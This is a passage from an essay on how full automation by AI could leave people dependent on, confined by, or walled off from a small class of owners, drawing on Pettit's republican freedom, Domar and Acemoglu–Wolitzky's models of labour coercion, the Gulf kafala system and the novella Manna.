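Many of the leading AI companies operate in the United States, which, unlike Oman in 1970, is a rich country with elections, courts and a working tax system. The tax system could matter a great deal, since Masi et al. (2024) find evidence that revenue from geographically concentrated resources such as oil weakens a state's ability to collect taxes. A country that can already tax its companies and citizens starts out more like Norway than Equatorial Guinea. China, the other leading AI power, has a capable state but no competitive national elections, so it lacks the protection that Masi and Ricciuti think mattered in India and Colombia.

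AI could also produce far more than 8,000 dollars per person a year, which would make supporting everyone cheap. That seems to matter, because Eibl and Hertog found that threatened rulers expanded welfare where they could most easily afford it. But more money would not help people whose rulers felt neither generous nor threatened.

AI may also be harder to monopolise than oil because people can copy a model, though not the chips and energy it needs.

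It also matters who receives the money first. Andersen and Ross argue that oil began to hold back democracy only when governments took the profits from private companies. AI profits go to companies today, and their home governments still depend mostly on other taxes. But a government whose workers had been replaced would depend on the owners for its money, whereas governments in the 1950s that received little from their oil could still tax farmers and workers.

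Voters in democracies can make rules for the wealth from AI before most of it arrives, an advantage Oman's people never had with oil. Norwegians made such rules early for their oil, after more than sixty years of stable democracy and while the state still needed their work.

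## Supported but powerless

Suppose the owners of an automated economy do share what the machines produce. Everyone gets a home, food, medical care and some spending money, but nobody outside a small group can influence how much they get or on what terms. People outside the group might live more comfortably than most people do today, so the claim that they would have lost something important needs an argument.

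Part of the worry is that the support might stop. Drago and Laine write in *The Intelligence Curse* that common sense should make people doubt that any arrangement in which they have no power will stay stable in the long run. Political thinkers have long made the stronger claim that depending on another person's goodwill takes away one's freedom, even if the goodwill never runs out.

### The kind master

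The philosopher Philip Pettit helped revive this view, which he calls republican because it goes back to the Roman republic. Roman writers thought that a slave with a kind master was still unfree, because he could do as he liked only while the master was willing. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) calls this relationship domination. One person dominates another by having the power to interfere with them at will, even if they never use it.

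Pettit compares this idea of freedom with two others. For Thomas Hobbes, people are unfree only when something stops them from doing what they want. Isaiah Berlin pointed out that, on that view, a prisoner could become free by learning to enjoy prison. Berlin thought freedom required every door to be open, including the doors a person doesn't want to go through. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut them, because even if the doorkeeper lets everyone through, people still pass by permission.

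Applied to people who live on the owners' support, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. People are free in a choice only if nobody else can interfere with it at will.
2. Owners who can stop a person's support at will can interfere with almost any choice that person makes.
3. The owners' kindness affects how they use this power, but it does not remove the power.
4. Lacking freedom in the choices that matter most is a serious harm, whatever one's income.
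5. So people who live on such support suffer a serious harm, even if the support never stops.

The second premise needs the most defence. For Pettit, interference includes removing an option, deceiving someone about it, or attaching a penalty that turns it into a different option. If a former payroll clerk would lose her rent money for joining a protest, she can still go, but she can no longer protest and keep her flat. The owners could attach the same penalty to seeing certain friends, moving to a certain town or publishing certain articles.

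Pettit thinks the offer of a reward simply adds an option if the person can turn it down, but reduces freedom in the same way as a penalty if nobody can reject it. A person with no other source of food can hardly reject an allowance, so on his view it reduces that person's freedom, even if an owner calls it a gift with conditions. The second premise therefore depends on people having no other way to live. A family with its own field and well could refuse the money, and the owners would have much less power over it.

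The fourth premise concerns what Pettit calls the basic liberties, such as speaking, meeting others, moving house and changing occupation. By his test, people have enough protection in these if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The test allows a good deal of inequality. One person may travel by private plane and another by bus, as long as the first has no power over the second. An economy with very rich owners could therefore pass the test, but not if a clerk had to consider how the fund's directors might react to a remark.

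### Two people with the same income

Imagine two former lorry drivers, Ines and Tomas, who each receive 3,000 dollars a month. A statute fixes Ines's payment, a court can order the government to pay it, and voters can dismiss the legislators who wrote the statute. Tomas's money comes from a fund whose directors can stop any payment without giving a reason, though they are decent people and have never done so. Ines and Tomas live in similar flats and take similar holidays. They are equally free if freedom means the absence of interference, but Pettit would say that only Ines is free, because Tomas depends on the directors' goodwill.

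Some critics think republicans are really talking about probabilities. Suppose Tomas's directors are so kind that he has a 1 per cent chance of losing his money in any year, while Ines's parliament is short of funds and her chance is 2 per cent. Tomas looks safer, and these critics would say he has at least as much of the freedom worth wanting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* traces this objection to William Paley in 1785. Republicans answer that Tomas still has a master, and that the aim should be to reduce the master's power over him rather than to make the master a better person.

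That answer won't persuade someone who cares only about what actually happens to Tomas. But his risk may be low because of how he behaves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a slave who learns to read his master's moods and stay on his good side, and so suffers less and less interference. Tomas might likewise avoid political meetings, praise the directors in public and drop a friend who criticises them. Anyone who counted only the payments he lost would find no harm. Ines, by contrast, can insult her ministers every day and still get her money. The 1 per cent figure also depends on the character of the present directors, and nobody knows who will succeed them.

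The philosopher Niko Kolodny raises a different objection, which Pettit (2026) tries to answer in *Domination and Subordination*. If the mere power to interfere with people makes them unfree, then everyone is always unfree, because enough others could always join together against any one person. Ines's fellow citizens could join together to abolish her payment, so her legal right to it would seem to make no difference to her freedom.

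Pettit replies that a group that might form one day is different from one that exists and knows what it can do. In his example, a café is full of hostile racists. If each customer knows that the others would back him up in telling a visitor to leave, the group has power over the visitor before anyone speaks. The customers would not yet have that power if they had the same feelings but didn't know that the others shared them.

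The reply preserves the contrast between Ines and Tomas, but it also implies that Ines's right may not protect her. If the owners in her country control the machines that police it, and each knows that the others would support a decision to ignore the court, they already dominate her, even though the statute is still in force and her money arrives on time. Her right protects her only if the people who might lose a case cannot overrule the judge.

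Well-meaning owners might program Tomas's payments so that nobody, including themselves, could ever change them. Republican theorists disagree about whether this would make him free. Some think it would, because power stops being arbitrary once reliable rules that everyone knows constrain it. Others think power remains arbitrary unless the people affected control it. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return them without 24 hours' notice. Bob can refuse to return them sooner, but Andrea made that rule herself, whereas Tomas had no part in setting the rules for his payments. The program would protect him from the directors' spite, but if his rent doubled, he would have nobody to ask for more money.

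### Pensioners, children and people on benefits

Nearly everyone already depends on others. Pensioners live partly on other people's taxes, children rely on their parents, and a surgeon would starve without farmers. If dependence alone made people unfree, most of ordinary life would count as unfree.

Pettit avoids this by separating dependence on another person's will from dependence in general. The surgeon needs farmers, but no single farmer can decide that she will go hungry, because she can buy from another. Pensioners in a functioning democracy can sue the government and vote against it, and the working majority has its own reasons to defend pensions, so they are in much the same position as Ines.

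Children are a harder case, because parents have much unsupervised power over them and most people think family life is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a relationship can be valuable overall even if parts of it are not. Laws that gave children rights reduced their parents' power and made childhood better, even if removing all of that power would destroy the family. Children also grow up, and most have parents who love them. The owners would have similar power over adults they had never met, and it would last for life.

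Republicans largely accept the objection as it applies to means-tested benefits. A claimant depends on an official's will if the official can decide that she has not looked hard enough for work. Republicans conclude that governments should change these benefits so that nobody has this discretion.

### What a basic income would change

Nobody has to please a caseworker to receive a basic income. Several republicans favour it for this reason, though others disagree. It could also help people stand up to employers. *Would a Universal Basic Income Advance Republican Liberty?* (2025) concerns exit costs, which are what people lose by leaving a job. A waitress with a bullying manager can leave more easily if she knows she will still be able to buy food.

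In an automated economy, a basic income would no longer serve as protection against employers, because the jobs would be gone. It would still stop an official from singling out one claimant, but whoever pays for the programme could cut it for everyone. Owners of land and energy could also raise their prices until the payment bought very little, even if the constitution guaranteed 3,000 dollars a month.

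Voters might prevent this outcome if the government still answered to them. But Hadshar warns in *Extreme power concentration* that if the economy changed very quickly, a vote every few years might come too late to influence much. Lobbying and misinformation could also distort the vote.

Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, recommends a basic income together with shared ownership of AI and taxes on AI capital. He measures people's economic power as the share of all labour income, including the earnings of AI workers, that goes to humans. This share falls to zero when machines do all the work, and a basic income of any size would not raise it by itself. The measure is crude because it also ignores any power people have through votes or shares, but it does distinguish having money from having bargaining power.

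### Equal standing

Elizabeth Anderson, another philosopher, asks how people stand in relation to one another. Emptywheel's *Freedom and Equality* (2019) quotes her definition of social hierarchies as "durable group inequalities that are systematically sustained by laws, norms, or habits". In a hierarchy of command, one group has arbitrary power over another. In a hierarchy of esteem, people admire one group and look down on the other. In a hierarchy of standing, one group's interests count for more in decisions.

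Supported people could have the least power, esteem and standing. The owners would decide what they lived on, people who judge others by their usefulness might despise them, and their interests might count for little. In an essay for the SSRC, an American social science organisation, Anderson treats wealth as one source of unequal standing, because businesses pay more attention to customers who can spend more.

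People would still be powerless even if they lived comfortably. Anderson's essay mentions women who married into wealth under coverture, the old legal rule that put a wife's property and legal identity under her husband's control. Such a woman could be held in much higher esteem than workers and still be powerless in relation to her husband. These wives are probably the closest historical parallel to well-fed citizens with no power, and many comfortable women campaigned to change the law.

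Kolodny thinks the real evil is inferiority to other people, which republicans misdescribe as domination. According to Pettit, the two accounts differ when people do not notice the power over them. If machines ran the fund so smoothly that Tomas never thought about its directors, Pettit would still call him unfree. Kolodny would consider him inferior only if the directors used or welcomed their power in a way he noticed, or if he deferred to it. Kolodny also thinks a person can be inferior only to another person, not to an organisation, so he would not object on this ground to a fund that nobody in particular controlled.

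Kolodny lists conditions that make unequal power easier to accept, such as when it is brief, covers only a small part of life, or is easy to escape. A manager's authority over a waiter ends with the shift, and the waiter can look for another job. But the owners' power over Tomas would affect everything he bought, and he would have nowhere else to go. By these standards, his position would be closer to that of a low-caste person than to that of an employee.

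However, supported people might be more equal to each other than they are now. A former surgeon and a former cleaner with the same income and no employer would have little reason to defer to each other. Anderson sees the choice between equality and hierarchy as a matter of values. Someone who cared mainly about equality among neighbours might think this is a good trade.

### A ruling class that nobody could join

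Rudolf Laine's main complaint about such a society is that people born outside the ruling group could never change anything important. Today people with little money sometimes beat people with a lot of it, because talent is hard to buy. Laine gives the example of Blue Origin, which started two years before SpaceX and had much more money for most of its history, but is now far behind. The Wright brothers, with the resources of a bicycle shop, built a working aeroplane before the well-funded Samuel Langley could.

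Exceptional people are rare and hard to recognise, and many will not work for whoever pays most. AI would remove these difficulties. Anyone who could afford the chips could run a thousand copies of a brilliant AI researcher, and the copies would work on whatever their owner chose. An investor could launch hundreds of companies without looking for founders. Laine expects politics to be among the last remaining routes to influence, since most people will probably still want humans in office. Outside politics, people's importance would depend on what their families did or owned before AI took over.

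Laine doesn't expect governments to undo the inequality. According to *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality that Laine relies on, large reductions in the past came from total war, violent revolution, state collapse and pandemics, and almost never from deliberate policy.

This loss would affect more than the few people who want to start a rocket company, because everyone else benefits when newcomers can replace those at the top. Workers can leave a bad employer for a new firm, and voters can turn to a new party. Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that capitalism and democracy both drive progress by encouraging the new to replace the old. People who could not replace a foolish or cruel elite would have to hope that it improved, which is another form of the dependence that Pettit objects to.

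Laine also objects, more personally, that a static society does not feel alive. This will persuade only people who share that feeling. People could still be ambitious in a choir, a football club or a family, and some would be relieved to live in a society where getting ahead no longer mattered.

### Whether people need work

Supported people would also lose their jobs, and people who lose their jobs today usually become less happy. Some of the harm comes from lost income, which the owners' support would replace. Some may come from shame in a society that expects adults to work, and the shame might fade once hardly anyone had a job. But many people also like being useful and having somewhere to go each morning, which an allowance would not give them. So the unhappiness of unemployed people today is an uncertain guide to how a whole population without jobs would feel.

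Some writers, including the philosopher John Danaher, think that losing most paid work would not be a loss. Many jobs are insecure, badly paid or dull, and they take up much of the day. Employers also have power over their staff, and one of Pettit's own examples of domination is the employer who can dismiss people at will. A cleaner who left such an employer to live on an allowance from the owners would then be under the owners' power, but would have much more free time.

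People with private incomes have often used their free time well. Charles Darwin never needed a salary and spent decades studying barnacles, orchids and earthworms as well as evolution. But most members of the old leisured classes owned land or shares, and many sat in parliament or ran the local courts, so although they show that people can live well without a job, we can learn little from them about living without power. Automation could also prevent people's efforts from making a difference to the world. Darwin's work changed biology, whereas an amateur naturalist in an automated economy might know that a machine had already made every discovery within reach.

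Losing paid work therefore seems a weaker reason to reject this outcome than losing power. People could probably build good lives without paid work, as many pensioners do, if they were free to choose what to do and had some control over the places and money they needed to do it.

### Compared with extreme poverty

People who have enough to eat can easily make these arguments. Hadshar reports that more than 800 million people live on less than 3 dollars a day, and that almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections. Many of the poorest people have little political power to lose. A woman might grow maize on half a hectare of rented land under a dictatorship. Her landlord can evict her, a moneylender can take her seed, and one bad harvest could leave her children hungry. If a distant fund paid for her food, a clinic and school fees, her life would be far better, even if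 she had no influence over the fund's directors.

She might become freer by Pettit's standards. Pettit includes poverty among the conditions that put people in the power of others, and a steady income would let her do without the moneylender and leave the landlord. She would have one distant master who seldom interfered instead of several nearby ones who often did. Republicans can also accept that freedom from domination is one good among others, and hardly anyone would choose hunger to avoid domination.

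This is a strong argument for accepting support, but it does not show that support has to come without power. An economy rich enough to feed her could also give her a vote on the terms and a court to complain to. The comparison also assumes the support is secure. If she gave up her tenancy and sold her tools, and the directors then stopped paying, she would be worse off than before.

The support might never reach her. Laine points out that governments would struggle to extend a basic income to non-citizens, and many of the world's poorest people live far from the countries where the leading AI companies pay tax. Cheap maize from automated farms could arrive in her market long before any payment reached her.

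## Confined to labour

People who received no payments would have to find work, and some owners might want to employ them despite having capable machines. Robots may improve more slowly than software, which would leave people doing manual jobs that AI plans and supervises. Some owners might want human servants as a mark of status, and some might enjoy having power over others. How harsh owners were in keeping people at work would depend largely on what the work was worth and what else people could live on.

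### Three degrees of confinement

The harshest degree is forced labour. The usual legal definition, from a 1930 convention quoted in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011), is work that a person does under threat of a penalty and has not volunteered for. The International Labour Organization, the United Nations' labour agency, estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021.

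In the second degree, a person may have chosen the job, but law or debt prevents them from leaving it. Until 1875, British employers could have workers prosecuted for walking out. Russian peasants could still change landlords in 1550, but a century later they were serfs. *The Causes of Slavery* (Domar, 1969) notes that historians disagree about whether debts or new laws did more to hold them.

In the third degree, nobody stops the worker from leaving, but he or she has no other way to live. Most people today have to work to eat, so this degree needs a limit, or it would cover nearly everyone. It would cover a cleaner if a single employer owned the land, the houses and the food shops for miles around, but not if she could work for any of ten firms and receive unemployment benefit between jobs, because she could then refuse the worst of them.

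### Hands for the machines

The most practical reason to keep people working is that robots are still clumsy. They succeed in only 12 per cent of household tasks, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, although they score 89.4 per cent on a simulated test of handling objects. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* reports that the lower figure comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark built around 1,000 realistic household activities. A robot succeeds only if it completes the whole activity.

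Progress since then has been quick. In September 2026 the robot maker Figure reported that its humanoids had completed 56 per cent of trials in 30 homes they had never seen (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). Without Figure's data on human behaviour, the robots completed 9 per cent. The trials covered only tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and Figure was testing its own product, so the 56 per cent is not directly comparable with the earlier 12 per cent. But coping with unfamiliar places had been the main obstacle. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) found in February that most demonstrations showed robots doing practised tasks in familiar settings.

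Rivière and Denain also found that robots typically took three to ten times as long as people. Robots can make up for some of this by working longer hours. One that works at a third of human speed for 20 hours a day does almost seven hours of human work, nearly a full shift. Warehouse robots that unload boxes already succeed more than 99 per cent of the time, while no robot had come close to assembling a piece of IKEA furniture. Sewing lies in between. Wang (2026) reports in *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* that a Chinese company's robots correctly separate pieces of fabric, a step that comes before sewing, 97 per cent of the time, but only for one type of fabric and one category of product.

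There are also very few humanoid robots. Manufacturers shipped about 25,000 in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier (Sellers, 2026, *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*). Only about 30 per cent went into real work. The rest went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and centres that collect training data. The market research firm IDC expects annual shipments to pass 750,000 by 2030, still a tiny number beside a human workforce of more than three billion. Another firm, Gartner, expects fewer than 20 companies to be using humanoids in full production in factories and supply chains by 2028.

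Those forecasts may be too cautious if AI can soon do all mental work, because it could then design and run the robots. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that the number of robots would then grow rapidly and that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. *The AI industrial explosion, part 5* adds that an AI able to do remote work could probably operate robots too, and that manufacturing them at scale would take only a few years. People might therefore be confined to physical work only briefly, though even a few years in a job they could not leave would be a long time.

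During that period, a former payroll clerk might repair electricity substations without any training. The AI would watch through a camera in her glasses and check every movement. It would tell her through an earpiece which bolt to loosen, much as software directs restaurant staff in the novella *Manna*.

Employers already use simpler versions of this. In an OECD survey of more than 6,000 firms in six countries, 90 per cent of the American firms used software to instruct, monitor or evaluate staff, compared with 40 per cent of the Japanese firms. Amazon dismissed about 300 people from one Baltimore warehouse in roughly a year for working too slowly. Software tracked each worker's pace and generated the warnings and dismissals, though Amazon said that supervisors could overrule it. Carvalho notes that Acemoglu and Johnson expect closer monitoring by AI to lower wages and make workers worse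 off.

These workers are not confined, because they can resign and many could find another job. But software that can direct and check them would be equally effective on people forced to work.

### When force pays

Whether owners would use force to get such workers depends partly on cost. The economist Evsey Domar suggested in 1969 that landowners turn to serfdom or slavery when land is plentiful and workers are scarce. His main example was Russia, where the state was at war for about half of the sixteenth century and could not pay its soldiers out of taxes. It gave them estates instead, and expected them to live off the peasants. But peasants were leaving for newly conquered land in the south and east, and landowners had to compete for them. Under pressure from the soldiers, the government gradually took away the peasants' right to move.

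Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can never all exist together. If peasants can find land of their own, they won't work for a landlord for less than they could earn farming it themselves, so the landlord has nothing to live on. The northern United States had free land and free farmers, but few landlords. Russia kept both free land and landlords by forcing its peasants into serfdom.

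In Domar's account, an owner compares the profit from a free worker with the profit from a slave. Suppose a free farmhand produces 100 a year and earns 70, while a slave, who has less reason to work well, produces 80 and costs 30 to keep.

| | Free worker | Slave |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 80 |
| Cost when workers are scarce | 70 | 30 |
| Owner's profit when workers are scarce | 30 | 50 |
| Cost when workers are plentiful | 35 | 30 |
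| Owner's profit when workers are plentiful | 65 | 50 |

When workers are scarce, the owner prefers slaves. As the population grows, free people compete for work until their wages barely cover their food. Slavery then costs the owner money and, in Domar's words, "becomes pointless", so the owner frees the slaves, but only as long as wages stay low.

The best-known objection to this theory is the Black Death, which killed so many people in the fourteenth century that workers became very scarce in western Europe. By Domar's reasoning, serfdom should have grown stronger, but it declined. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* describes historians' argument that the survivors had better alternatives, including vacant farms. Domar admitted that his hypothesis was of little help here. He thought English landowners disagreed about whether to stop peasants from moving, because those who had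 lost the most workers wanted to attract workers from other landowners.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky built a model that allows for both effects. An employer decides how much to spend on "guns", a term that also covers guards, confiscated identity papers and courts that side with the employer. The employer then offers to pay the worker if the work succeeds. A worker who refuses is punished before escaping to whatever other life is available.

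Making refusal worse by 10 lets the employer reduce the payment by 10. If the worker succeeds nine times in ten, the employer saves 9 on average, but if the worker succeeds only half the time, the employer saves 5. Threats are therefore worth more to an employer who wants people to work hard. The employer adds force until the cost of a little more equals the saving:

*η* × *χ*′(*g*) = *a*

Here *g* is the amount of force, *a* is the chance that the worker succeeds, which rises with effort, and *η* × *χ*′(*g*) is the cost of one more unit of force. Employers use more force when the output is worth more, when force is cheaper, and when workers have worse alternatives. Workers with worse alternatives accept harder work, so they succeed more often, and the employer has more payments to avoid by using force.

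The shortage of workers after the Black Death encouraged forced labour by making workers more valuable, but also discouraged it by improving their alternatives. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think alternatives such as towns mattered more in western Europe. In the east, where forced labour spread as the population fell, high grain prices probably mattered more.

### What this implies for an automated economy

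Domar wrote about farms, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky also wrote about mines and plantations. Nobody has been able to test whether their theories apply to an AI-run economy.

| | Effect on force in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model | Likely change as machines replace workers |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the worker's output | Higher value, more force | Falls in most jobs, but may rise in those that machines cannot yet do |
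| The worker's other ways to live | Better alternatives, less force | Get worse, unless people have land or a secure income |
| Cost of force | Cheaper force, more of it | Falls, as cameras and drones replace human guards |

Two of the three changes would encourage forced labour, so automation might not make it die out gradually. But once a robot can do a job for less than the price of a person's food, the owner would lose money even by using a slave. Before that point, if millions of former clerks and drivers competed for the remaining jobs, wages would fall to the bare minimum, and people would work to avoid hunger without guards forcing them.

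Outright slavery would be most likely where human labour was still scarce and valuable but workers had few other ways to live. Suppose an owner were racing to build power stations in a desert and robots could not yet do the wiring. People willing to go there could demand high wages, so the owner would gain a lot by stopping them from leaving. A technology that automates only part of a job can create this situation. Domar mentions Eli Whitney's cotton gin, which made American slavery much more profitable. The gin separated cotton fibre from its seeds, so planters could sell far more cotton and wanted more people to grow and pick it.

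According to Acemoglu and Wolitzky, coercion is relatively rare in work that requires care or skills specific to one employer, partly because people avoid learning skills that would only make them more worth coercing. An AI that told workers what to do would remove much of the protection that skill has given them, because the owner would no longer depend on what they had chosen to learn.

Perfect supervision would also change the result. Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that employers cannot dictate how hard people work. If the camera in the clerk's glasses let her employer dictate her effort, the value of her work and her alternatives would no longer affect how much force the employer used. Only the cost of force would matter, and AI would probably make force cheap.

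Domar added that economic conditions alone do not produce serfdom, because a government has to be willing to enforce it. Voters who still controlled the courts and the police could prevent it no matter how profitable it became.

### Tied to a sponsor

The oil states of the Gulf show what confinement by law can look like in a rich economy. Migrants do most of the private-sector work there, and in Qatar they make up more than 90% of the labour force. Under the *kafala* (sponsorship) system, a migrant's right to live in the country depends on a particular employer. Under the strict form of the system, a worker who leaves that employer without permission can lose that right and face arrest and deportation. Many migrants arrive owing money to recruiters, so going home early could ruin them.

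Gulf rulers hardly need their own citizens' labour, and they support those citizens generously. They tie foreign workers, whose labour they do need, to employers. This fits the idea that rulers coerce people whose labour is valuable to them, although the evidence comes from only one region and the governments also have political reasons to control a large foreign population.

A reform in the United Arab Emirates gives some evidence of how much employers gain from the restrictions. From 2011, migrants whose contracts had ended could move to a new employer without the old one's consent. The economists Suresh Naidu, Yaw Nyarko and Shing-Yi Wang found that the reform raised the earnings of migrants already in the country, but that firms recruited fewer people from abroad and paid these new recruits less.

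Other Gulf states have also loosened their rules. In 2020, Qatar stopped requiring workers to get their employer's permission to change jobs. Saudi Arabia relaxed its rules for many workers in 2021 but left out domestic staff. Maids and nannies work out of sight in private homes, often live with their employers, and are among the easiest workers to abuse.

### Servants and the enjoyment of power

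Owners might still want human workers even after robots could do everything. *Four Futures* compares a society in which the rich keep servants for status with nineteenth-century England and with parts of India today. Russian history gives this idea some support. Domar notes that as late as the first half of the nineteenth century, novelists and other writers measured a landowner's position less by his land than by the number of "souls", or registered male peasants, he owned. The shortage of workers that had first made peasants so valuable had probably ended by then.

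In Carvalho's worst case, by contrast, household robots replace the servants. Robots do not steal, gossip or quit, and many owners might prefer the privacy. A household full of human servants might look grand in one generation and old-fashioned in the next.

Demand for servants as status symbols could keep only a small part of humanity in work. If 10,000 owning families each wanted 100 servants, they would employ a million people. To employ five billion adults, each family would need 500,000. Owners would also have little reason to use force when so many people would volunteer for a warm room and regular meals. These servants would mostly be in the third degree of confinement, staying because life outside would be worse.

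The desire for power over others is more dangerous because it has no such economic limit. In the book that grew out of his essay, Frase writes that "having power over others is, for many powerful people, its own reward", a line quoted in a 2018 review in the New Statesman. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, employers regard force as an expense and use it only to save on wages. An owner who enjoyed being obeyed would be willing to pay for that pleasure, and might find robots a poor substitute for people because robots have no wish to disobey.

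Forced prostitution shows that a market for unwilling people could survive full automation. The International Labour Organization counted 6.3 million people in forced commercial sexual exploitation in 2021. Some buyers might accept machines instead, but others would want a human being. Nobody knows how many owners would want people for this or other kinds of cruelty, but even a very small number could do enormous harm if no court could stop them.

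Rulers might also put people to work just to keep them occupied. Frase mentions an income that people would receive for doing make-work. A government that feared idle crowds might pay people to sweep streets that robots had already cleaned, and stop paying anyone who stayed at home.

### What would be wrong with it

A person who cannot leave a job loses control of most of the day, and often of where to live and whom to see. This is domination in Pettit's sense, but it goes further than dependence on an allowance because the employer uses the power every hour. Workers are also easier to abuse when leaving would mean arrest or hunger, because a violent manager knows they have to put up with it.

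Exploitation, a separate wrong, means taking unfair advantage of someone's weak position, for example by paying a worker 30 for work worth 100 because they have nowhere else to go. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that in their model, workers always lose more from coercion than employers gain, because employers spend some of what they take on guards. So even someone who cared only about total welfare, not who received it, would have a reason to object to coercion.

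Some of the work would also waste people's lives. A footman might stand by a door for forty years only because his employer likes to see him there, and the street sweepers would know that their work made no difference. An electrician in the desert would at least be building something that machines cannot yet build.

One objection is that many servants have been proud of their work, and that calling their lives wasted is condescending. A fair test would be to give servants a secure income and see who stays. Those who stayed would not be confined to the work, and there would be no need to pity them.

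A harder objection concerns people who work only because they would otherwise go hungry. If a woman accepts a job at 4 dollars an hour because it is the best she can find, the employer has improved her position, and banning the job would make it worse. This is a good argument against simply banning bad jobs, but it does not excuse whoever made her alternatives so bad. In Domar's model, the government first gives landowners all the land, so peasants are free to move but must work for somebody. Owners who bought up the land and blocked a basic income would be doing much the same, and could not fairly take credit for then offering her a job.

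### Exploited or ignored

The economist Joan Robinson wrote in 1962 that the misery of being exploited by capitalists is nothing compared with the misery of not being exploited at all. She was thinking of poor countries with too few jobs, where people without work envied those in the factories. Migration to the Gulf supports her claim. Most migrants know the work will be hard, and many return for a second contract because the wages feed their families and pay for school.

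Robinson's remark also fits the argument that workers have leverage when someone needs them. Even an employer who uses force has to keep workers alive and fit enough to work. Acemoglu and Wolitzky add that such employers still have to reward effort when they cannot observe it perfectly, and that coerced workers often receive nearly as much income as similar free workers. Carvalho suggests that brutal feudal lords might look humane compared with an elite that needed nobody.

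But being needed helps people much less if they cannot leave. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, employers use more force on more productive workers, so a worker who becomes more valuable may end up worse off. Slaves in the American South were extremely valuable to their owners, who defended slavery more fiercely because of it. That value protected the slaves from starvation far better than from whipping, sale or the loss of their children. A person might reasonably prefer unemployment, even with a real risk of hunger, to such a life.

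Robinson was comparing a bad job with no job and no support. If people were offered a secure allowance instead, most would choose it over forced labour, and many would choose it over standing by a door. Her remark is therefore a reason to fear exclusion without support, but it doesn't justify owners in confining anyone, because an economy rich enough to replace its workers could afford to feed them.

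The leverage would also be temporary. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, expect capable robots to make employers less reliant on workers and less responsive to their needs. The electricians in the desert could stop the project this year, but perhaps not in five years. If they were still free to strike, they would do better to demand land or a share in the power station than higher wages, because they would still own the land or the share once robots could do the wiring.

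## Kept apart, watched and pacified

The electricians in the desert could hold up a project because an owner still needed them. People whose work nobody needs have to press their demands by marching, occupying land or threatening revolt. The fourth condition, that ordinary people cannot force a better deal, depends on whether owners could prevent such action. They might move people out of reach, use AI to find organisers before a crowd gathers, or keep everyone too well entertained to care.

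### Walls around the rich and around the poor

In *Four Futures*, Frase considers what a frightened elite could do about a large population it no longer needed. It could share its wealth, though he expects that to encourage further demands, or it could hide. Frase borrows the term "enclave society" from the sociologist Bryan Turner, who used it for a society where governments and other bodies "immobilize flows of people, goods and services" with walls, paperwork and legal exclusions. Frase's examples include gated communities, private islands, ghettos and prisons. He imagines drones and private soldiers protecting the rich in small enclaves surrounded by misery. He is dividing the whole world into rich and poor, so many workers in rich countries count as rich.

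Turner (2007), in *The enclave society*, argued that modern societies contain a deep contradiction, because the economy needs workers who can move while governments want to control their territory. He was answering sociologists who thought globalisation was making borders matter less, and he pointed to new walls in Israel, in Europe and along the US-Mexico border. Turner (2010), in *Enclosures, enclaves, and entrapment*, adds that goods travel fairly freely but people do not, and that new biological technologies offer better ways to track and contain people.

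If AI replaced human workers, the owners of the economy would no longer need labour from the people they wanted to keep apart, and so would lose one reason to let them in. South Africa's apartheid government tried to keep Black people in separate "homelands", but mines, factories and white households needed them as workers, so it had to let millions into the cities under the pass laws. It repealed those laws in 1986, after decades of defiance, partly because industry wanted a settled urban workforce.

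If the owners wall themselves in, everyone else can still move about, meet and farm whatever land the owners have not taken. Other people lose those freedoms if the owners wall them in instead, and the owners gain the use of all the land outside the wall.

### The blocks in *Manna*

In the novella *Manna*, Marshall Brain, a long-time advocate of basic income, imagines an America where robots have taken most jobs and the government houses the unemployed in blocks they cannot leave. Karl Widerquist, in a review, calls the novella essentially a thought experiment about two ways a society might react to full automation. Brain made the blocks grim on purpose because they are part of the bad reaction.

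The narrator, Jacob Lewis105, is a school administrator. Software called Manna dismisses him on a Friday afternoon. It already has data showing that he cannot pay his rent, has no chance of another job and has had no offer of a bed from a friend. Two robots escort him out and ask whether he has other work, someone to stay with or any other means of support. He answers no each time, so they assign him a room and ask him to board a bus.

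His building is a windowless brown cube, 417 feet on each side, made of cheap clay foam. The government had decided that giving choices to people on welfare was expensive, so it replaced their cheques with rooms and meals. Each cube originally held 76,800 people in single rooms of five feet by ten, and bunk beds are now doubling that number. Every room has a television, and robots keep the building spotless and serve acceptable food in 15-minute shifts. Fewer than 1,500 cubes could hold every welfare recipient in the country.

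Residents may go for a walk whenever they like, but if Jacob goes too far, robots stop him and politely explain that there is construction ahead, or a flash flood, or a rabid dog. They let him turn back, but if he moves in any other direction, they inject him and he wakes up in his room. He may leave for good once he has a means of support, but only Manna could give him one. The residents don't riot, because cameras and microphones cover nearly all public space and the authorities jail anyone who even discusses a protest.

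Saving money is a weak reason to build such a place. The robots can put up a cube in a week, so they could presumably build decent houses cheaply too. Owners would have a better reason if they wanted the land or feared the residents.

### Why it is a prison when nobody is hungry

Jacob calls his building a prison, though he admits that the food is good and the robots are respectful. He is confined both by the robots at the edge and by other people's ownership of everything beyond them. Students and sailors also live in small rooms and share bathrooms, and Jacob would still be a prisoner in a large flat with a view. Removing the robots would change more than better housing would, but perhaps less than he hopes. He could walk back to his old city, but he would have no money or home there and no way to get either, so he might have to return to eat.

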